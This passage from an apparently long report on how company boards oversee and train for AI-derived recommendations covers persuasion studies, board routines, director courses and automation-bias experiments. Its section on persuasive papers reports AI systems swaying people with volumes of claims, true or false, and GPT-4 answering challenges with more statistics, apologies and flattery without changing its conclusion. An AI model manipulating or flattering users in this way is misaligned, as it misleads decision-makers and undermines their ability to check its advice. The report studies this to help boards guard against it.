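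*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported a less encouraging result on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it when the AI was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more than half the time. This imbalance did not appear when the researchers had people solve parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answer.

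Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by about a third of a standard deviation. The formula predicts this result when reviewers cannot reliably tell a strong system's good advice from its bad advice. Results varied widely between experiments, and combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. That last finding is only a correlation, but it fits a board's role, since directors are unlikely to improve the bank's forecast by adjusting it and would do better to ask whether it covers towns with only one branch.

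### Strong forecasts and persuasive papers

AI forecasting has improved so much that directors can no longer assume their own instinct is a useful correction. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets AI bots against professional forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. On another benchmark, AI has likely caught up with people who have an exceptional forecasting record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

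Few directors forecast as well as the professionals at Metaculus. On the kinds of questions those professionals forecast, a director who lowers a good system's figure because it feels too high will probably make it less accurate, because *p* in the formula has risen and her *c* has not.

The results do not show that any particular company's system is good, though. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so a supplier cannot cite the record of the best ten as evidence for its own system. The contest questions also concern public events that resolve within months. Whether customers in a small town will stay with a bank after it closes their only branch depends partly on information that local staff have and the system lacks. Four of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot.

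Modern AI systems can also argue very convincingly for their advice, even when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed a political issue or a charity by text with either an AI or a person. The AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the charity experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

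The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell when the other side was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's suspicion was only 0.05.

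The participants were members of the public with no board pack to consult, and the AI's average influence on their attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But a board often votes on the day it hears the argument. A manager who wants a proposal approved can also tell an AI to write the strongest case for it, much as the researchers did. A long list of supporting facts in a board paper is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation is right, unless somebody has checked the facts.

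Arguing with the system is also a weak check. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 people at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answer, its replies added more statistics, and when they persisted, the replies added apologies and flattery, but the conclusion stayed the same. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might change its answer more easily. Whether a model changes its answer under pressure doesn't show whether the first answer was right, so the consultants needed to check the figures outside the chat.

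A director can also ask for the case against a recommendation. In experiments on fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people relied too much on a model's verdict when they saw it with its evidence or its confidence. Showing them two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this. If management submits a paper arguing for closing the branches, the board could ask for an equally long paper, based on the same data, arguing for keeping them.

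### A routine for the board

A board can use the following routine for the few recommendations where a mistake would have serious consequences. Before anyone reads the recommendation, the company secretary sends out the basic facts, and each director privately writes down an estimate and a reason. For the bank, a director might write that it will keep 80% of the income, or between 70% and 90%, because older customers dislike the app. The chair collects the notes before the discussion and speaks last, which makes it harder for directors to defer to the chair or each other.

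Writing down a view first takes a few minutes and helps show whether the AI influenced the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person and an AI agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have reached the same view alone, unless the person decided before seeing it. Writing down a view does not prevent influence, though. The executives in the Nvidia experiment made private forecasts and still became more optimistic after using ChatGPT.

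Each director should therefore also write down what would change her mind. The director who expects 80% might accept 95% if the model had been accurate in towns with a single branch. Finding that result in the full paper would give her a good reason to move to 95%, and she will know if she has found 30 other facts instead. Directors who already favour the plan should write down a result that would make them vote against it.

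The board should also agree in advance when a recommendation needs more scrutiny. Torys' *(Circuit)Board Strategy* (2025), a law firm's guide for directors, advises companies to set out when information about AI should go to the board. The board can base its thresholds on the costs and error rates. Managers might act alone in familiar cases where they can reverse the decision within a month, but refer to the board anything that could lose more than €5 million a year or that falls outside the cases used to test the model. The board could also set a threshold for when its own estimates differ from the system's. If the directors' middle estimate is 70% and the system's is 95%, the two fall on opposite sides of the bank's 75% break-even point and lead to opposite decisions. The board should then ask someone independent to find out why the figures differ before it follows either its instinct or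 the system's plan.

Finally, the company should record what people did with each recommendation, why, and what happened afterwards. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend that people who decide with AI be able to justify their overrides and see data on their own performance. The log has to include the recommendations people accepted as well, because overrides alone reveal neither *c* nor *f*. After 50 recommendations it might look like this:

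| | Accepted | Overturned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Advice was wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Reviewers caught four of the system's ten errors and overturned two of its 40 correct recommendations, which raised accuracy from 80% to 84%. The estimate of *c* is very rough, because four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Most boards would need years to collect even this much data. The company can learn faster by combining records of the many similar decisions that managers make below the board.

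Forecasts given as probabilities need a different test. If a system gives a project a 70% chance of success and the project fails, the forecast may still have been good. The log should group these forecasts by probability so that directors can check whether, for example, roughly seven in ten of the projects given a 70% chance succeeded.

A board that rejects a plan usually doesn't find out whether it would have worked, so the log will be missing some outcomes. Where it can, the board should avoid an all-or-nothing decision. The bank could close five of the 30 branches, including some that are the only one it has in a town, and compare the share of income it keeps with the forecast of 95% before deciding on the remaining 25.

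## How a training programme for directors can be designed

Before designing a training programme, a board should find out what its directors already know. Published figures are only a rough guide, because most rely on directors' opinions of their own boards or on companies' descriptions of their directors, and few come from tests.

### What directors know now

In 2026, 87% of the companies in the TSX 60, an index of large Toronto-listed companies, reported that their boards directly oversee AI, up from 58% in 2025. *Corporate AI Governance* (2026), which announces a paper by IVADO, a Canadian research and training consortium, adds that few companies give details of how they manage the risks. *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (Kervin, 2026) reports from the same paper that only 6% of TSX 60 directors met the researchers' criteria for AI literacy. At that rate,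 most boards of ten would have one literate director or none. The figure depends heavily on the criteria, which IVADO's announcement does not give. One of the announcement's three recommendations is to define AI literacy for boards, so there is evidently no accepted standard yet.

Counts of "AI experts" on boards are also a weak measure of what directors know. Fasken (2026) found that 20% of the Canadian companies it surveyed had directors with specific AI knowledge. In the United States, an analysis by the accounting firm EY found that nearly half of the Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). The experience they described ranged from running a company that was growing through AI to completing a certificate in AI ethics. Directors' knowledge can hardly have nearly doubled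 in a year, so much of the rise probably reflects what companies choose to mention.

Other surveys ask directors to rate their boards. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* credits McKinsey with a survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and nearly a third said AI was not on their agendas. These figures may be Deloitte's. Duncan Sinclair gave a similar figure for board agendas, just over 30%, on the podcast *Be It Resolved*, citing a 2025 Deloitte survey of 695 people. Corporate Board Member quotes the head of Deloitte's AI institute saying that 79% of board members have limited or no AI knowledge. Whether the correct figure is 66% or 79%, it is a self-rating, and directors who know little about AI may not realise how much they don't know.

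Only 17% of boards had an AI education plan for directors, according to a report from NACD, the American directors' association, cited by Axios. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for NACD, describes a survey of 211 respondents about their boards' AI oversight activities. More than 62% said their boards had set aside agenda time for AI, but only 21% said their boards had audited where the company was using it. These figures show only whether a board has taken a step, so a plan for a single talk would presumably count as an education plan.

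Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, wants companies that use or develop AI to disclose how their boards oversee it, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). It also recommends that boards continue their education, appoint directors with AI expertise, or both. A board could satisfy this recommendation by recruiting one expert. Sandlin and colleagues argue instead that every director needs basic knowledge of AI and that a board cannot rely on a single member or committee. Their view fits the law better, since each director has a duty of care and a lone expert can easily be outvoted.

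### What the competence frameworks ask for

Torre, Teigland and Engstam (2019), in *AI leadership and the future of corporate governance*, based an early framework on interviews with experts and with directors and top managers at some of Sweden's largest multinationals. They concluded that boards lacked competence in guiding how the company builds and uses AI and in supervising how it governs AI. They recommend a cycle from the World Economic Forum and Accenture in which a company creates, stores and analyses data, then communicates and acts on the results. The cycle is easy to remember but has no separate step for validation. A director who knew only this cycle might never ask whether the bank's past closures resembled the 30 branches it now wants to close.

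NACD's 2023 guide tells directors to ask about the accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, provenance and fitness of data, and it explains bias and drift. For education, it suggests management presentations, outside experts, AI events and personal study of AI research, but a director could use all four without learning to recognise a bad answer to those questions.

The 2025 guide by Sandlin and colleagues divides oversight into strategy, capital allocation, risk and technological competence, and lists warning signs for each, such as running several AI pilot projects without deciding in advance what would count as success. These lists would make good material for exercises. The guide also recommends that boards include AI in their evaluations of directors and verify directors' claims of AI expertise, which is sensible if some companies accept a single certificate as proof of expertise.

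The principles that KPMG and INSEAD published in May 2026, based on discussions with more than 25 board members, include continually advancing the board's "collective knowledge" of AI but set no training hours, required level or test. The Institute of Directors' *Professional Development Overview 2026* (2026) describes a broader British framework of 16 competencies, grouped into knowledge, skills and mindset. The institute suggests using it for 360-degree assessments, in which colleagues rate a director. Colleagues can tell whether she speaks up, but not whether she should have caught an error that they also missed.

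The Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body whose members include company secretaries, comes closest to describing what a trained director should be able to do. Its checklist includes the question of whether directors have "sufficient practical competence to interrogate AI outputs and challenge assumptions". Boards answer this question about themselves, however, and most would probably say yes.

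The frameworks generally list strategy and risk among the subjects directors should understand, and most add data and ethics. None appears to specify how many errors a competent director should catch, or how many sound proposals she may wrongly reject.

### What existing courses teach and test

Most courses for directors still cover governance in general. *Director Education Opportunities* (2026), a catalogue from the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists a University of Michigan board programme that covers "emerging technologies" together with cybersecurity and data privacy. Singapore's institute of directors offers an AI elective within a larger programme (SMU's *AI Governance*).

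Several courses deal only with AI. NACD offers a certificate taught partly by academics from Carnegie Mellon University. AICD's *Stay ahead in today's tech-driven world* describes a "sprint" that the Australian institute runs with the University of Sydney and Deloitte. UNSW's *AI for Board Directors*, a two-day university course in Sydney, costs A$3,950, and Institute of Directors New Zealand's *AI Governance For Boards* costs members NZ$310. The table also includes the British institute's general certificate because it has exams.

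| Course | Content | Length and method | Assessment or credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, Effective AI Oversight for Directors | Strategy, regulation and ethics of AI | 22 hours online in ten modules, within six months | Final exam |
| AICD, AI Fluency for Directors Sprint | How AI works, data, risks and limits, overseeing AI projects | Two weeks online, with self-paced modules and live sessions | Optional project for a digital badge |
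| UNSW, AI for Board Directors | Strategy, risk, business cases, law, workforce | Two days in person; 18 hours with preparation, according to StudyNext | Digital badge |
| Institute of Directors New Zealand, AI Governance for Boards | Governing AI from the boardroom | Four hours online, self-paced | Four professional development points |
| Institute of Directors, Company Direction (general) | Directors' duties, finance, strategy, leadership | Four modules | 16 multiple-choice questions per module |

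The exams show that directors' institutes are willing to test their members. But a multiple-choice exam mainly tests whether a director knows what terms such as "drift" mean. Alice Perkins, who chaired the Post Office, wrote down the right question about Horizon but did not know what to do with the information. A multiple-choice exam would probably not reveal that weakness.

The Australian project comes closer to real work because participants apply what they have learned to their own organisation. University of Sydney staff review the project before issuing the badge. They can judge whether it makes sense, but would find it hard to spot an error in a company's data. Nobody marks the reflection questions in the course workbooks (University of Sydney's *AI fluency sprint*). None of the AI courses appears to give directors a flawed recommendation and count how many notice the flaw.

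### Briefings and hands-on use

A briefing is a quick way to teach basic terms and show directors what can go wrong. Sandlin and colleagues describe an insurance company whose lawyers and outside specialists briefed the board on lawsuits over AI bias and leaked data. Another board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, one from its own company, one from a competitor and one from a neighbouring industry. Each demonstration showed the system's inputs and outputs and what the company gained.

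The demonstrations created urgency by showing the directors that competitors were already using AI. That is useful for a board that has ignored the subject, but demonstrations usually show systems working. The teacher should also demonstrate a system that failed, stop before revealing the cause, and ask each director to write down a question for management. The group can then see which questions would have exposed the problem.

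Hands-on sessions can build on habits that many directors already have. The trainer gives them an approved AI tool and an old board paper that is no longer confidential. Each director asks the tool for a one-page summary, reads the full paper, and marks every condition or doubt that the summary left out. The director then asks it for the strongest case against the proposal and checks the main figures in that case. Finally, the directors compare results to see how differently worded requests led to different summaries of the same paper.

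### Tracing a recommendation to its data

In a tracing exercise, directors follow one of their company's AI-derived recommendations back to the original records. They first need to know which systems the company uses. Sandlin and colleagues suggest asking management for a map of its AI tools, the data each one can reach and the controls on it. The board itself should choose the recommendation, preferably one at least a year old, so that directors can compare its forecast with what happened.

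The directors start with a figure in the board pack and ask for the analysis behind it. They then ask which version of the model produced the analysis, how the analysts tested that version, which data they used and where those data came from. At each step someone has to produce a document, and the directors note where the documentation is weak or missing. At the bank, the directors would trace the 95% forecast to the 40 closures after the merger, and a map would show what those branches had in common.

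This takes more preparation than a lecture and may embarrass whoever wrote the original paper. But it improves the company's records even if the directors forget the details, because staff have to find any missing documents.

### Rehearsing a crisis

EY's *The path forward* recommends regular simulations to prepare boards for AI incidents. Sandlin and colleagues describe one in which directors had to respond to a lawsuit accusing their company's AI of discrimination. The exercise was part of the company's mandatory training for directors. Independent experts led it, using case studies of how other companies had responded. The exercise revealed gaps in the board's procedures, and Sandlin and colleagues call it successful, but they do not report whether the directors supervised AI better afterwards.

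A similar exercise could use the tool that flags poor performers among 1,000 staff. Suppose its two groups are day workers and night workers:

1. The facilitator gives the directors a letter from a lawyer representing night workers who lost their jobs after the tool flagged them.
2. The head of human resources reports that the tool is 91.7% accurate and finds 80% of poor performers in each group.
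3. The facilitator also has the rates at which the tool wrongly flags good workers, which are 5% for the day shift and 15% for the night shift, but reveals them only if a director asks.
4. A journalist calls. The directors have 15 minutes to decide whether to suspend the tool, who will do it and what to tell the staff.
5. In the discussion afterwards, the facilitator shows which questions would have revealed the difference between the shifts, and whether anyone asked them.

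The exercise teaches directors to ask for the right figures under pressure and shows whether anyone has the authority to switch the tool off. But they already know from the lawyer's letter that something is wrong, whereas in an ordinary board meeting they would have to notice it themselves.

### Rehearsing with seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that trainers deliberately put into an exercise to see whether participants find it. The trainers start with realistic recommendations and have an independent specialist check that they are sound. They then add one fault to some of them and write the answer key before anyone takes the test. The pack must contain enough information to find each fault, otherwise the exercise only measures luck or general suspicion. Six suitable faults are:

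- The analysts tested a forecast only on cases unlike those in the proposal.
- The summary omits a condition that appears in the appendix.
- A high overall accuracy figure hides frequent errors about one group of people.
- The system's objective leaves out a cost that the board has said it cares about.
- Nobody has compared the forecasts with results since a new competitor arrived.
- An AI agent's paper uses 40 records, although its log shows that it should have found 52.

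The trainers include sound papers to identify directors who object to everything, and for the same reason they should not say how many faults there are.

Directors first read the exercise papers alone, since a discussion would hide who had noticed which faults. They then decide on the papers together, as in a board meeting. Trainers should never plant a fault in a real board pack, because the directors might act on it. They should also label every exercise paper clearly so that nobody later mistakes it for a company record.

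### A one-year programme for a board of ten

The following programme is an illustration for a board of ten at a company like the bank, with four directors on the risk committee. The hours and pass marks are judgements, and nobody has tested the programme as a whole.

| Month | Activity | Hours per director | Teacher | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline test: 12 short recommendations, six with a seeded fault | 2 | Outside assessor | None |
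| 2 | Core module: data, validation and drift | 3 | University statistician | Choose which of three validation reports fits a proposed use, and explain why |
| 3 | Core module: hands-on use of AI summaries | 2 | Outside trainer | Find at least three of four conditions missing from a summary |
| 4 | Tracing one of the company's recommendations | 3 | Internal auditor, with the model's builders answering questions | Identify the source records, the test and the weakest step |
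| 5 | Core module: goals, fairness and law | 3 | Employment lawyer and a staff representative | Turn one ethical principle into a rule that a system could fail |
| 6–8 | Review of one live system, for the risk committee only | 8 | Independent model specialist | Write a review that covers permitted uses, error rates and grounds for suspension |
| 9 | Crisis simulation | 3 | Outside facilitator | As a board, ask for error rates by group and name who can suspend the system |
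| 11 | Seeded-fault board pack: 12 new recommendations | 4 | Outside assessor | Find at least four of six faults; send back at most one of six sound papers |
| After a major change | Refresher | 1 | Independent model specialist | Explain what changed and whether the earlier tests still apply |

Every director spends 20 hours on the programme, and members of the risk committee spend 28, not counting refreshers. Although the committee does extra work, the other six directors still have to understand the system. The committee reports the system's limits to them in plain language, and they must then decide whether to rely on it.

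In the two tests, each director either approves a paper or sends it back with a written reason. A fault counts as found only if her reason identifies it, and sending back a sound paper counts as a false alarm. These two counts correspond to *c* and *f* in the formula for when review improves decisions. Half of the test papers are faulty, a far higher share than a good system should produce, so false alarms will outnumber catches more easily in real work than in the test.

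Suppose the ten directors find 21 of 60 possible faults in the first month and raise nine false alarms over 60 sound papers. If they find 36 faults in the eleventh month and raise six false alarms, they have become better at telling good papers from bad, but if they raise 24 false alarms, they may mainly have become more suspicious. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of papers are equally difficult, so the assessor should test both sets on other people beforehand.

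Twelve papers are too few to judge an individual reliably. A director who finds 80% of such faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound papers would pass about 80% of the time. One who finds half of the faults, with the same rate of false alarms, would still pass about 30% of the time. The results should therefore be used to decide who gets more coaching, not who keeps a seat on the board. A director who fails could spend two hours on the kinds of fault she missed and then try a fresh set of papers.

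In the final session, directors work alone for two hours, decide on the papers as a board for one hour and discuss the answers for one hour. As a group, they should catch at least five of the six faults and send back at most one sound paper. If two directors spot a fault alone but the board still approves the paper, more teaching about data will not help much, and the chair needs to find out why the two said nothing or why nobody listened.

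Directors take a refresher after a new version of the model, a new source of data, a new use or a serious error. For example, if the bank's system begins to use data on visits to its app, the directors need to know whether anyone has retested the system, but they don't need to repeat the lesson on what validation is.

### If directors lack the time

A non-executive director who gives a company 200 hours a year would spend a tenth of them on this 20-hour programme, leaving less time for debt, safety or choosing the next chief executive. That seems reasonable if the company's prices or staffing depend on an algorithm, but it would be excessive if the company uses AI only to take notes. The programme takes slightly less time than NACD's certificate requires.

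Boards can also avoid some of the extra work. Many already set aside meeting time for AI and could use it for the tracing exercise or the simulation. Boards that are legally required to train in technology risk could include some of this material in that training. A director who sits on several boards needs to take the core modules only once, because validation means the same thing at a bank and at a railway.

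A board that can spare only six hours should keep the tracing exercise and a shortened seeded-fault test. Directors can read about the basic ideas on their own, but reading is unlikely to show them which errors they overlook.

### If the content dates quickly

Some material about AI goes out of date much faster than the rest. Torre and colleagues wrote in 2019, before chatbots were in common use, but their advice that directors should understand the quality and ownership of data still holds. NACD's 2023 guide describes the EU's AI Act, which is now law, as a proposal, but the guide's questions about the completeness and provenance of data are still current.

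The core modules should concentrate on ideas that last, such as testing on unseen cases and comparing error rates between groups. The law and the abilities of particular products belong in short refreshers, which are easy to rewrite. The faults planted in practice papers also need regular revision. An obvious arithmetic mistake might have been realistic in an early chatbot's paper, but a current system is more likely to produce a fluent paper with a missing record or an unsuitable comparison. Sandlin and colleagues list one-off AI training for employees as a warning sign, and the same reasoning applies to directors.

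### If the teachers have something to sell or hide

Many of the organisations that teach boards about AI have a commercial interest in it. Deloitte helps present the Australian course, KPMG helped write the principles, and both firms sell advice on AI. IVADO recommends more board education and offers training itself. Their material may still be good, but a firm that sells AI projects has little incentive to dwell on when a company should cancel one. APRA criticised Australian boards for this kind of reliance on vendors.

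Managers have a different conflict of interest. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being supervised set the terms of their own supervision. They were writing about reports to the board, but training can have the same problem. A manager who chooses the example for the tracing exercise will naturally pick a system with tidy records and good results.

Vendors and managers should have a role in the training because they know the systems best. They can explain how a system works and answer questions, while the board chooses which system to examine and an outside assessor sets and marks the tests. The assessor should report to the chair or the risk committee and should not sell the company anything else. This may cost a small company too much, but two companies that don't compete could share an assessor or exchange disguised exercises.

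The company secretary can organise much of this. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Training Courses* lists a session of under five hours that prepares governance professionals to lead discussions of AI with their boards. But company secretaries often report to the chief executive as well as the chair, so it would be awkward for them to mark the directors' tests or choose which of the chief executive's systems to examine.

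## Experiments on training people to supervise AI advice

No one appears to have published a trial that measured how company directors handle AI advice after training. Researchers have run such experiments on engineering students, intelligence analysts, schoolchildren and members of the public, and have tested doctors who had already taken a course. Some of the training helped and some did not, but the results are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things.

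### Knowing more, finding errors and deciding better

Training can teach people more about AI, help them find more of its errors, or improve the decisions they make with its help. In the formula for when review improves decisions, finding more errors means a higher *c*. Better decisions also depend on *f*, because people trained to be suspicious may also overturn more correct advice.

Knowledge is the easiest of the three to measure. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about training a language model scored 55.22 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for a control group. A higher score does not show whether they would notice a bad forecast. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for AI literacy training of educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge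 tests and interviews. They studied 87 educators who built chatbots as part of an online course. They analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half and found that the educators' tests of their chatbots did not match how other people used them. A board could collect similar evidence by comparing the questions recorded in its minutes before and after a course.

Catching an AI's errors can conflict with deciding well. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) did not test training, but it had people answer 24 art questions with AI advice that was misleading on five and correct on 19. On the five, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The people who held up best on those five tended to do worse on the other 19 (a correlation of −0.42). A similar test in dermatology showed a weaker pattern. A trainer who counted only the errors people caught would have given the highest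 marks to some of those who made the least use of good advice.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms long before chatbots existed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students learned to find faults by hand and heard a warning that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults.

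In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then did not report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached a dangerous state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to respond), presumably because the first group had now experienced a failure too.

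The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its diagnosis, with practically no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had not made them more careful about bad advice. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more when the aid gave no alarm. A seeded-fault exercise for directors should therefore include both wrong recommendations and missed alarms, such as a monthly report with no alerts for a month when sick leave doubled.

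Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% had first looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. This suggests that directors may need more than better information. Centro's directors were in much the same position, with the papers on the group's loans in front of them.

The experiment was small, and 18% of a group of eleven is two people. The students also dealt with a fault every few minutes, unlike a board. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This conclusion seems right about following bad advice but too pessimistic about silent failures, which the students with experience noticed far more often.

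### Practising on a model's mistakes

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how short lessons on machine learning affect the public's reliance on a model. Other studies ask people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), participants found a tutorial for this task useful, and one called the training "very beneficial", but they could not understand why certain words were signs of a fake.

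He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, used the same task to test something close to a seeded-fault exercise. They analysed the answers of 234 people, recruited online, who judged two batches of ten reviews. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change the answer. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each batch. Between the batches, 177 participants trained on eight more reviews. They looked for flaws in the AI's explanations, decided whether its advice was right, and found out after each review whether they had been correct. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without this training or any feedback.

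Accuracy fell from 67% before the practice to 63% after it. When people had started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the practice and 30% after. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% after. These changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one without practice, so there is no sign that the practice helped, though it may not have caused the decline.

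He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off relying on it. The practice may have added to this, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the real ones. A seeded-fault pack in which six of twelve papers are faulty has the same problem. Trainers can make fewer of the practice papers faulty, or at least finish by showing directors how often the company's own system has been wrong.

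Like the participants, directors will increasingly have to decide when to trust a system that is better at the task than they are. Judging hotel reviews otherwise has little in common with judging a plan to close branches. The participants earned five pence for each correct answer and had no special knowledge to contribute.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) was a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course, the same length as the illustrative programme for a board of ten. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them had access to the unaltered recommendations,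 while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Doctors with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

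The trial shows that bad advice can mislead professionals even after a substantial course. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and doctors without it might have done worse. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed ones. Some of those doctors caught the error, and others may never have looked at the advice.

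This task is among the closest in these experiments to reading a board pack, because experienced doctors read cases and decided how much to rely on a recommendation. But the doctors were experts in the subject of the advice. A director who has never run a bank branch has less knowledge to help them spot a wrong forecast about one.

### Two short courses that helped

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), half an hour of training made 32 US government intelligence analysts better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images. The analysts judged 40 pictures, watched an expert explain the typical flaws of AI images with many examples, and then judged 40 more. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare performance on the same pictures with and without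 training. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%.

Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points because the analysts raised fewer false alarms. This is unusual. In an experiment cited by Kamali and colleagues, by contrast, training made people nearly 20 points better at recognising fake faces but 5 points worse on real ones. The analysts' course included real photographs, warned against relying on any single clue and had them apply the method to new examples. In another study Kamali and colleagues cite, a written checklist without examples or feedback made no significant difference. This suggests that giving directors a list of good questions will achieve little unless they practise using it.

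The study was small, and the true gain on real photographs could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. It also measured how well people find errors when the clues are in the picture, whereas the fault in a board paper is often an omission.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) examined a course's effects on results as well as checking. Of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these questions left out important information.

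Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, but the two groups accepted complete questions about equally often. After using an incomplete question, workshop pupils followed it up with another question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final scores were modestly higher. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

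In the workshop, the pupils practised checking an answer against its purpose in subjects other than science, and then did so on the science problems in the test. Schoolchildren are very different from directors, but directors also need to apply this skill to new cases, because the next recommendation they receive will not look like the one in the course.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

A course might also make people overestimate how well they can supervise AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is only a correlation. Nobody in the study took a course, and confident people may be more likely to learn about AI.

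In an experiment with 249 people, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI. A director who leaves a course with an inflated view of her skill could therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

People also find it hard to tell whether AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced did not indicate whether the AI had helped. Because every student received the lecture, the study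 cannot show what the lecture contributed.

Among the French pupils, too, questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did. Asking directors at the end of a course how confident they feel is likely to be just as uninformative.

### Changing the procedure

A company can change how people receive advice instead of training them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds. Some push people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is, for example by showing how certain it is.

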